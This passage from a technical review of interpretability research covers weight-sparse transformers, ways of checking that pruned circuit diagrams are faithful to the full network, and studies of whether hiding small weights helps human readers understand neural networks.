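Even within the limit, many parts are hard to read. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) present a public tool for exploring one of the Python models, and warn that the tool has not been fully validated. One neuron in that model is strongly negative for the function name `sorted` and strongly positive for the keyword `for`, so it needs two descriptions. They also mention an attempt to explain single weights, which became *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse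 Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Since frontier models are too expensive to train this way, Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished dense model and connected the two with bridges, which translate activations from one model to the other before each attention or feed-forward layer.

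Training has two goals besides predicting text. The translated activations should match the real ones in the other model, and the output of mixed models should match that of the dense model. A mixed model takes its early layers from one model and the rest from the other, with a bridge in between. There are too many possible mixtures to train on them all, so the ones used in training switch between the models only once.

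To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in a sparse model and carried the change over to a dense model with four layers. The first channel indicates the type of quotation mark. When they gave the dense model a string in double quotes but set the channel as if the quotes were single, the probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. The second channel is strongly negative on lines that begin with words such as `if` or `while`, which should end in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

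These experiments show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes it through matching connections. A diagram of the sparse model would explain the dense one only if the connections matched. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

They suggest training bridged models on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take less computing power than covering everything a frontier model does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise proposes two ways around the need for so much computing power, which are extracting sparse circuits from dense models and making training more efficient. Gao writes in a summary that the main long-term aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

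### Cheaper ways to get few connections

Yan and colleagues' method rewrites each matrix of a dense model as a product of two sparse ones. They compared it with sparse training from scratch, using versions of GPT-2 Small with about 26.8 million nonzero weights each. Rewriting and retraining the dense model took 20.6 million tokens and gave a loss of 3.44, while the model trained from scratch needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45. The 20.6 million tokens don't include the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but someone who already has a dense model doesn't have to repeat that training.

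On two of four tasks, the circuits from both methods were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did almost no harm or even helped, so the search had not found the parts the model needed. But this is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because about 32 percent of the weights were nonzero, some 300 times the density of their sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues didn't limit the number of active signals.

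Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used the same kind of sparse training on models with about 416 million weights, setting between 25 and 90 percent of them to zero, which would leave about 42 million in the sparsest. The models learned to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When the training examples came in more varied formats, accuracy fell, especially in the models with 75 percent of their weights at zero. Sheng and Fu's models are as large as Gao and colleagues' usual ones and much denser, but they handle only nine kinds of problem, so they don't show that the method scales to general language.

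Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) leave the weights dense and make attention sparse instead. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, they start from a finished model and train it to use as few attention links between positions in the text as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44 percent of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, reproducing 90 percent of the model's behaviour on a copying task took nine attention heads instead of 61. The method works on much larger models than weight-sparse training does, but which links remain depends on the text, and the feed-forward layers are as hard to read as before.

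In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead. Each feed-forward layer of their small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each position send a signal. A dense model with the same loss needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, but its neurons were harder to interpret. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a language model predicted which passages would activate them with 87 percent accuracy for the sparse model and 61 percent for the dense one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

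Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98 percent. Keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95 percent of that probability, and removing those 11 reduced it to a fifth of its original value. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons met the same standard, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits explains one prediction rather than a whole task. Each neuron still has 512 weights, so Korznikov and colleagues draw lines to show the measured influence between neurons instead of the weights.

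## How can a filtered picture be checked against the network?

A picture that leaves out most of a network can look sensible and still be wrong about how the network works. Researchers check such a picture by switching off parts of the network, running it again, and comparing the results with those of the full network. These tests range from easy to pass to very strict.

### Sufficiency and necessity

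The sufficiency test switches off everything the picture hides. If the network still behaves the same way, the drawn part is enough to produce that behaviour. The necessity test switches off the drawn part and keeps everything else. If the behaviour disappears, the network needed the drawn part. Researchers currently use both tests. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a part of a language model counts as necessary if mean-ablating it brings the model's preference for the grammatical form close to zero.

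Redundant units can mislead both tests. If two units each detect an opening quotation mark and the network needs only one of them, a picture that shows just one passes the sufficiency test even though it leaves out the other. The same picture fails the necessity test, because the other unit takes over when the one shown is removed. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes this kind of redundancy, in which a parameter affects the behaviour only when the main circuit is missing.

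Testing one connection at a time can make unnecessary connections look necessary. If one connection adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one changes the score, but removing both leaves it unchanged. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that a circuit can therefore seem as small as possible when it isn't.

The results also need a baseline. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a proposed circuit with random ones. The proposed circuit should match the full model better than random circuits do, and removing it should do more damage than removing a random one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) looked for small sets of nodes in an image classifier that reproduce its decisions about a single class. These circuits agreed with the full model on about 90 percent of test images. Random circuits of the same size agreed on up to 68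 percent, and guessing would give about 50 percent.

Zhang also tested the circuits by restoring weights instead of removing them. Zhang deleted the smallest 70 percent of the model's weights without retraining, then put back only the deleted weights inside one class's circuit, a few percent of the total. Across 100 classes, each tested separately, this undid 81 percent of the damage. Restoring about as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42 percent. The circuits therefore included small weights that mattered, which a magnitude cut-off would have hidden.

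### What should replace a missing signal?

Anyone who switches off a unit has to choose a value to replace its output. Suppose a unit outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half.

- Zero ablation replaces its output with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average, 5.
- Resampling ablation replaces it with the unit's output on some other input, so 4 or 6.

Zero ablation removes the whole signal, including the part that never changes. Mean ablation removes only the variation, but the average it passes to the next layer may be a value that never occurs in normal use. Resampling gives the next layer familiar values, but they carry information about the wrong input. Li and Janson's *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (2024) proposes using whichever constant gives the ablated model the lowest loss, which leads to smaller circuits.

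The choice between zero ablation and resampling can change which connections belong in the picture. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The network uses one of its connections only for information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the picture has to include the connection. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy from another input, so the picture can leave the connection out. Both pictures are right, but the one made with resampling shows only connections whose information varies with the input.

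The choice of ablation method also changes the score. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The researchers who found it reported that it kept 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues got lower figures with resampling than with mean ablation. They got much higher figures when they ablated connections instead of whole nodes, in one case with a median well above 100 percent. Results for individual sentences also varied widely, so they recommend describing the procedure precisely and testing the worst case as well as the average.

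Gao and colleagues used mean ablation for their weight-sparse models, and acknowledge that it was much harder for their circuits to pass a test with resampled values. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual values should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it. That is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but their method searches many possible circuits for one with a low loss, so it can find the rare cases in which unusual values help.

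### A circuit for a nonsense task

Jacob Drori found evidence of this problem in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). He trained two-layer weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and used almost the same method as Gao and colleagues to search them for circuits. The tasks were to choose between "he" and "she" after a name, between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names, and between a question mark and a full stop.

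Gao and colleagues' main result mostly replicated. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits, though a commenter on his post had generally found the opposite. He later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

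He then gave the search a task the model had no reason to learn. The right next word was "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is", and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with an accuracy above 95 percent. The ordinary "he" or "she" task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but worrying that such a small circuit could do it at all.

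The model can already tell male names from female ones, so the search probably only had to connect that signal to the wrong words. Choosing which nodes to keep is a form of training, and it can produce behaviour the full model doesn't have. Earlier studies that Drori cites got good results on image tasks by masking untrained networks, whose weights were random. Zhang found a similar effect in the image classifier. When the search had to assign images of one class to an unrelated class, it found circuits that did so with 93 percent accuracy on new images.

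Even on the real tasks, Drori's circuits worked differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head at the end of the sentence attends strongly to the name, but in one pruned model the same head attends equally to every word. The pruned model still gets the right answer because the remaining nodes that supply the head's values respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. Someone who studied only this circuit would miss an important step in the full model's calculation.

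Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another node's activation at the end of a sentence did not separate questions from statements in the full model, but the node did separate them after pruning. Comparing each drawn node's activations in the two models on the same inputs is a simple way to catch such changes.

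### How layer normalization can hide the damage

Layer normalization, a step in most transformers, divides the signals at each position by a measure of their overall size. If pruning shrinks the signals, this step amplifies those that remain.

Suppose many nodes together add 2 to the signal for the right answer, and the overall size of the signals is 10. Normalization divides by the overall size, so the right answer gets 2/10 = 0.2. A pruned model might keep only a tenth of the signal for the right answer, or 0.2. If the overall size has fallen to 0.5, the right answer gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, twice as much as in the full model. If the pruned model's signal were divided by the full model's 10 instead, the right answer would get only 0.02.

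Drori tried freezing the divisors at their values in the full model, but then needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. When Zhang froze them in circuits trained on the correct labels, accuracy fell by up to 22.6 percentage points. Freezing them during the search made it unstable, and nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang therefore divides by the larger of the full model's value and the current one, which rules out amplification.

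### New inputs and new random seeds

A circuit may work only on the examples used to find it, so Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, test theirs on separate ones. But new examples of the same kind may allow the same shortcut. In Drori's task with two names, a typical sentence is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to Leo. The two names had opposite genders in every prompt used for the search, so two rules gave the right answer:

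- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89 percent of the opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of the same-gender ones, so it must have been using something like the first rule.

Drori ran the search 100 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule. They had all passed the sufficiency test on opposite-gender prompts, and more prompts of that kind would not have exposed the mistake.

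Freezing the normalization didn't reliably solve this. It improved the results on same-gender prompts in one model and made them worse in a smaller one. Drori notes that the 100 runs for each model shared the same tuned settings, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference.

Repeating a search also shows how much of the picture depends on chance. When Zhang extracted circuits twice from the same model, the circuits were about the same size, but only 65 percent of the nodes found in either run appeared in both. Zhang therefore compares circuits by size rather than by their nodes. Agreement between runs would be some evidence for the picture but not proof, since a search could find the same shortcut every time.

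A stricter test is to look for the inputs on which the circuit and the full model differ most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied this test to three published circuits. Two of them failed to behave like the full model, including the GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary.

Drori concludes that his experiments show a flaw in the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about whether training weight-sparse models is a good idea. A better algorithm might find faithful circuits in the same models, and researchers would then have to check whether those circuits are still smaller than the ones in dense models. He expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because their pruning doesn't directly minimize the loss, but he didn't test this.

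### Switching off only some of the hidden parts

A commenter on Drori's post suggested a stricter test. They had seen similar problems and suspected that a search can get almost any result by removing important parts that cancel out. Suppose the drawn part of a network contributes 3 to a score, and two hidden parts, A and B, contribute 5 and −5. The total is 3 with or without A and B.

| Switched off | Score |
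|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A and B | 3 |
| The drawn part | 0 |
| Only A | −2 |
| Only B | 8 |

The picture passes the sufficiency test because the score is still 3 without A and B, and it passes the necessity test because the score falls to 0 without the drawn part. But A and B each have a large effect, which becomes visible when only one of them is off. If the hidden parts didn't matter, removing or weakening any combination of them wouldn't change the result.

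There are far too many combinations to try all of them. A stochastic test tries random ones, while an adversarial test uses the slope of the loss to search for the most damaging one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues use both tests to train their decomposition method, VPD. They think circuits found with ordinary learned masks are very unlikely to survive an adversarial test.

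Even VPD holds up only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the full and altered models' predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. If the full model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability of about 44 percent, and a divergence of 40.2 would mean a probability of practically zero.

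However, a strong enough adversary can also make a good picture fail the check. Suppose 10,000 hidden connections each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Removing them all typically changes the sum by about 1, but removing only the positive ones changes it by about 50. In the reply, the adversary must therefore remove the same combination of connections for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit the noise in each input separately. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which combinations someone would realistically want to remove, and on which inputs.

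### Testing a magnitude cut-off

A plain magnitude cut-off doesn't use the loss to choose which weights to hide, so it can't select parts that cancel out or produce a circuit for a nonsense task. Passing the sufficiency test is therefore better evidence for a picture made this way than for one made with a learned mask. But if the model is large, a picture with few enough lines to read will usually fail the test.

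The simplest sufficiency test sets every hidden weight to zero, without retraining. For mean ablation, one also adds the average contribution of the hidden weights to each unit's bias:

new bias = b + the sum of w × (average of x) over the hidden weights

For the four-weight unit whose third input is always 20, the new bias is 6.0 + 0.1 = 6.1. With the two drawn weights, this gives the full sum of 6.6, while zero ablation gives only 0.5. When mean ablation does much better than zero ablation, the hidden weights mostly supply a constant, and the author can correct the picture by printing the new biases next to the units.

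A picture made with a magnitude cut-off can also fail the necessity test. One showing the 7,000 largest weights in LLaMA-7B, excluding its super weight, would fail because the model works almost as well without those 7,000 weights.

One can test random subsets of the hidden weights by multiplying each weight by a random number between 0 and 1, running the network, and repeating this many times. Testing across random seeds requires training a second network from new starting weights, because a cut-off always gives the same picture of the same network. The two networks' units won't match, so their individual lines can't be compared, but the number of lines needed to reach a given loss can be.

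### Plotting loss against density

A test at one cut-off doesn't show how much the result depends on where the cut-off is. A density sweep repeats the sufficiency test at many cut-offs:

1. Choose a range of densities, such as 100, 50, 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.1 percent.
2. For each density, keep that share of the weights, starting with the largest, and set the rest to zero without retraining.
3. Run the network on examples that played no part in choosing the cut-off. Record the loss and the KL divergence from the full network's predictions.
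4. Do the same with equally many weights chosen at random.
5. Plot the results against density, and mark the density of the published picture, the full network's loss and the loss from guessing.

If the loss curve is still almost flat at the picture's density, the drawn weights are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on those examples. Turner and colleagues' curve for virtual weights, ranked by effectiveness, was nearly flat down to a density of 30 percent. If the loss at the picture's density is already close to that of guessing, the picture shows where the largest weights are but can't explain what the network does with them.

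The curve may also have bumps, where showing more weights increases the error. With weights of 3.0, −1.1 and 1.0 and every input at 1, the full sum is 2.9. Keeping only the largest weight gives 3.0, an error of 0.1, but keeping the two largest by magnitude gives 1.9, an error of 1.0. A bump like this is a sign that a low error at one cut-off may depend on hidden weights that cancel.

The KL divergence is useful because a picture should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Zhang found that some circuits trained on the correct labels recognized their class more accurately than the full model did, at 90.4 percent against 82.6 percent. These circuits don't describe how the model makes its decisions, but they would look excellent if judged by accuracy alone.

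Densities are comparable only if they count the same things. Bhaskar and colleagues matched CodeLlama-13B's performance on a logic task using less than 0.04 percent of its connections. But these connections join whole components, such as attention heads, and each can involve thousands of weights. The removed connections also carried signals from an altered input instead of zeros. If a picture covers only one layer, the sweep should remove weights only from that layer.

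Someone who publishes a picture with a magnitude cut-off should therefore state:

- whether the network that produced the reported results still had the hidden weights
- the cut-off in each layer, the density, and any rescaling of the weights before the cut
- the loss with only the drawn weights and no retraining, next to the losses of the full network and of equally many random weights
- what replaced the hidden signals, and whether the test froze the normalization
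- which inputs the test used, with the result for the worst group of inputs as well as the average.

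## Do fewer connections help a reader understand?

A diagram can represent a network accurately and still be no use to a reader. People who hide small weights usually assume that a diagram with fewer connections is easier to understand. Researchers have tested this assumption by trying to read pruned networks themselves, asking language models to describe individual weights, and giving tasks to human volunteers.

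### A digit classifier with 539 weights

In an early experiment, contributors to an online forum pruned the small digit classifier with 26,432 weights to see whether they could then understand it. They used Frankle and Carbin's procedure of pruning, resetting and retraining. With 539 weights left, about 2 percent of the original number, the network still classified 90.5 percent of test digits correctly, compared with just over 95 percent before pruning.

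A graph of the entire calculation, with a node for every input and operation, had 963 nodes and 1,173 lines. The researchers who drew it could learn very little from it.

To simplify the graph, they drew the weights from the pixels to each first-layer unit as a small image, which replaced most of the lines. They also made a separate graph for each of the ten outputs. Some images showed recognizable shapes, while others looked like randomly scattered pixels. The later layers were still hard to follow.

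An image of 784 weights is as easy to look at as an image of ten, so pruning the first layer no longer served a purpose. In a second version, they left that layer whole and pruned the later ones more heavily than before. This network kept 95 percent of its original weights, over 45 times as many as the first version. It was more accurate, at 93.5 percent, and much easier to read. The score for the digit 2 was constant, so the network output "2" whenever the other scores were low enough. But the first-layer images had become harder to interpret.

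One reader of the post used the diagrams to explain why ink near the bottom edge counted against a 1. The data set centres each digit by its centre of mass. A 7 has most of its ink at the top, so its foot reaches lower than a 1's. If this is right, the network relies partly on how the images were centred, and centring them differently would test the idea.

The experimenters also pruned a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The diagram showed that the network did not use one of its inputs, the cart's velocity, yet it got the maximum score.

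The method failed on a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so one weight can produce many lines in the graph. With only 187 weights left, the graph for a single output had up to 1,659 nodes, and accuracy had dropped to 80 percent. The number of weights in a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard its graph is to read.

### How many lines can people follow?

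Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, surveyed 152 experiments in which people read node-link diagrams of all kinds. Three quarters of the experiments used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 lines, and the median was about 50 nodes and 73 lines. Most of the experiments that used graphs with 1,000 lines or more showed participants only part of the graph at a time.

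These numbers show what researchers expected people to cope with, not a measured limit. Yoghourdjian and colleagues found peaks at 20, 50 and 100 nodes and suspect that experimenters picked round numbers. Still, the graph of the 539-weight classifier was far larger than most people have been asked to read. Size was its main problem. It wasn't especially crowded, with 1.2 lines per node against a median of 1.5 in the survey.

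Crowded lines also slow readers down, but less than one might expect. In *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (2014), quadrupling the density of lines made people 33 percent slower at tasks about individual nodes and 25 percent slower at tasks about the network's connections. It did not significantly affect their speed at tasks about groups of nodes. Hiding lines should therefore help most when a reader has to trace particular connections.

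The answers to all these tasks are visible in the drawing. Someone may trace a path correctly through a filtered picture of a neural network and still misunderstand the network.

### Does a single weight have a meaning?

A diagram with few lines is more useful if each line has a meaning of its own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for such meanings in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by having a language model write a rule for when a weight matters. Their procedure for each weight is:

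1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every position in a sample of text.
2. Take the positions that account for 90 percent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side, and show them to a language model.
3. Ask for 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that says whether the weight matters at a given position.
4. Score the rules, keep the best one, and test it on fresh text.

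The scores come from switching the weight off in some places and leaving it on in others. Let L be the loss of the full model and L_off the loss with the weight off everywhere. L_rule is the loss with the weight on only where the rule says it matters, and L_rest is the loss with it on only in all the other places. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_off − L)

inverse = 1 − (L_rest − L) / (L_off − L)

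A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose the loss is 2.3400 for the full model and 2.3410 with the weight off. If turning the weight on only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If turning it on only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2.

The overall score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which gives 0.8 in this example. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. The rule must not apply to more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would have perfect recovery but be uninformative. A random rule that applied to 40 percent of positions would score about 0.4.

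Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of nonzero weights from four models. The two weight-sparse models were Gao and colleagues' Python model and one that Drori trained on simple stories. The two dense models were Pythia-70M and a dense counterpart of the story model. The table gives the percentage of weights that passed. For the last column, a weight's average score over ten fresh samples had to pass the threshold and differ reliably from chance.

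| Model | Text used to write the rule | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strictest test lowered all the rates but widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave the results for one fresh sample, which were 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The current abstract's range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models matches none of the columns.

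Weights with a larger effect on the loss were more likely to have a reliable rule. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. When the effect is below about a millionth, each score is one tiny difference divided by another, so it is mostly noise. Dense models had very few weights with a large effect, which may explain part of the gap between dense and sparse models, but the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects. Someone drawing a sparse model therefore has a reason to choose lines by their effect on the loss, though about three quarters of those lines would still have no reliable rule.

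Many of the rules are simple. For example, one weight in the Python model matters at the words `import` and `from`, and that rule recovers all of the weight's effect. Some rules also capture details that a description of the whole neuron would miss. One neuron in the same model responds to numbers, and several of its nine nonzero input weights specialize in numbers with one, two or three digits.

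However, a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. A reader who knows that a weight matters at `import` still doesn't know which predictions it makes more likely. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge this, and also that their Python rules can't express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person. For one weight that helps keep the model from closing a string too early, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use the preceding eight tokens scored 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a meaning that the rules couldn't capture.

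The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four, and the percentages differed by up to about 30 points between them, though the order of the tested models stayed the same. They also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count weights set to zero as explained. By that count, a model with 99 percent of its weights at zero would be at least 99 percent interpretable even if nobody understood the rest.

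### When people read the weights

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested human readers on the last layer of an image classifier. This layer computes a score for each class, such as "quill", from 2,048 features supplied by the rest of the network. They refitted only this layer, using a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. In the network they used for the human study, each class's score then depended on about 39 features on average.

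Each task showed people five features of one class, without telling them the class. Each feature was shown as images that strongly activate it, with a number for its importance. People had to choose which of three photographs the network gave the highest probability for that class. There were 1,000 tasks for the original layer and 1,000 for the refitted one, and five paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk did each task.

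People chose the right photograph 63.0 percent of the time with the refitted layer and 35.6 percent with the original, each with a margin of about three percentage points. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. When the right photograph showed something that didn't belong to the class, they chose it 57.3 percent of the time with the refitted layer and 30.6 percent with the original, so they must have been predicting the network's behaviour rather than just recognizing objects.

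This is nearly a direct test of display filtering. Wong and colleagues picked each layer's five features at random from those whose weights were more than 5 percent of the largest. People shown the original layer therefore saw it with its small weights hidden, and they learned almost nothing from it. But five features are probably a larger share of the relevant ones in the refitted layer, which may explain some of the difference.

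Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy when a layer could use only the features with the largest weights, and when it could use only the rest. They kept the top ten features per class for photographs and the top five for reviews.

| Task | Last layer | All features | Only the largest | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 1,000 classes | Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| | Refitted | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
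| Places, 10 classes | Original | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| | Refitted | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Positive or negative reviews | Original | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| | Refitted | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

With only its five largest features, the original review classifier was barely better than chance, and it lost almost nothing when they were removed. A picture of those five would have been easy to read but almost irrelevant to how the classifier worked. For places, the ten largest features were enough on their own, but the remaining features were also enough without them. In the refitted layers, the largest weights were nearly enough on their own, and the network failed without them.

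A refitted layer can also reveal a problem in the original. Wong and colleagues examined a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained to be less biased against identity groups. The refitted layer showed that the classifier treated words for such groups as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. This was much harder to see in the original layer, but it affected the verdicts of both. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the verdict to non-toxic 74.4 percent of the time with the refitted layer and 62.2 percent with the original.

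Another option is to prune the network separately for each input and explain only how it handles that input. In *SPADE*'s (2023) user study, people tried to identify which areas of an image had influenced the network's output. They were right 69.8 percent of the time when the network was first pruned for that image, and 56.7 percent otherwise.

### Does pruning make single units clearer?

A connection between two units is hard to interpret if nobody knows what those units respond to. Pruning might help, for example by removing a unit's weaker and unrelated inputs. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. It compared the image areas that activate each unit with areas people had labelled as showing a colour, texture, object or scene. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5 percent of the two areas combined.

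The number of interpretable units, among the 2,048 examined, stayed about the same until only 16.8 percent of the network's weights were left, then began to fall along with accuracy. By this measure, pruning did not make the network easier to understand. With 11 percent of the weights left, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those still responded to the same concept. However, the networks were retrained from an early stage of training after each cut, so these results are little evidence of what hiding small weights does to a finished network.

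von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used a different measure on InceptionV1. It gives a unit a high score if the images that activate it strongly look alike. The correlation between the share of weights removed and the average score was 0.092, or practically none. Networks with an accuracy of 0.1 percent, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give, could still score highly. A unit that responds to red is easy to describe whether or not the network uses it sensibly, so clear units don't guarantee that a reader can understand the network's decisions.

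In Zhang's image classifier, retraining made important units worse at distinguishing their class from others, and pruning made up for a little of that loss. Zhang scored this ability on a scale from 0.5 for chance to 1. The original network scored 0.853, and retraining it without pruning lowered its score to 0.773. Removing 70 percent of its weights and then retraining gave a score of 0.791, which is worse than the original but better than retraining alone. In a second, similar network, pruning made this score slightly worse. Studies that compare a pruned and retrained network only with the original can't separate the effects of pruning and retraining.

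Several studies find that light pruning helps, but they examine heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a decision. In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) gave Mechanical Turk workers 37,500 tasks with heat maps from VGG-16. Removing half the weights improved both the workers' results and the network's accuracy, while heavy pruning made the explanations worse. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) compared heat maps with the outlines of objects. Accuracy and the heat maps improved together when they removed about 15 percent of one network's weights and 26 percent of another's, but they found no such level for ViT-B-32, a vision transformer.

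*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) also reports that moderate pruning made heat maps more focused and faithful. A common test of faithfulness is to delete the pixels a map marks as important and measure how quickly the network loses confidence. Zhang found that pruned networks lost confidence faster no matter which pixels were deleted. The map's advantage over deleting pixels in random order fell from 0.18 in the original network to 0.01 in one with 90 percent of its weights removed. Without the random comparison, the heavily pruned network's maps would have seemed better than the original's.

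Heat maps leave out the connections, so these benefits don't show that a diagram of the weights becomes clearer. There is less evidence for language models, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes the effect of pruning on their features as largely unexplored.

### Tidier weights without simpler decisions

Pruning can make a network's wiring look much more orderly. Zhang measured modularity, which is higher when units form groups with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The score rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 with 70 percent of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90 percent removed.

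Pruning did not make the network's decisions simpler. Zhang held all the class circuits to the same standard of agreement with their own networks. On average, the circuits used 15.0 percent of the nodes in the original network and 15.8 percent in the pruned and retrained ones. Circuits in the pruned networks had only about a third to a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. They made up a slightly larger share of their networks' remaining weights than the original circuits did of the original network's weights.

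This seems to conflict with the much smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse language models. However, Gao and colleagues counted connections, while Zhang counted nodes. Gao's models also learned under a limit on connections from the start. Zhang suggests that a network trained this way can organize its calculations around having few connections, while pruning removes weights from calculations already organized for a dense network. Nobody has tested this by training Zhang's type of image classifier with sparse weights from scratch.

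### Can a clear picture make people less careful?

An orderly diagram might make readers more confident without making them more accurate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides related evidence from four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about an apartment, and participants either could or could not see its weights. All four versions gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

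People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what the model would predict, which supports the idea that a short list of weights is easier to understand. However, these people were no better at deciding when to follow the model. Two of the test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't.

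Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people missed the model's mistakes because they had too much information, not because they trusted the model too much. When a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw all eight weights also did worst overall, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. If they are right, hiding some weights could help people notice mistakes. But their model had at most eight weights, and the display hid none of them. A picture of a neural network with some weights hidden could also mislead people about what the network does.

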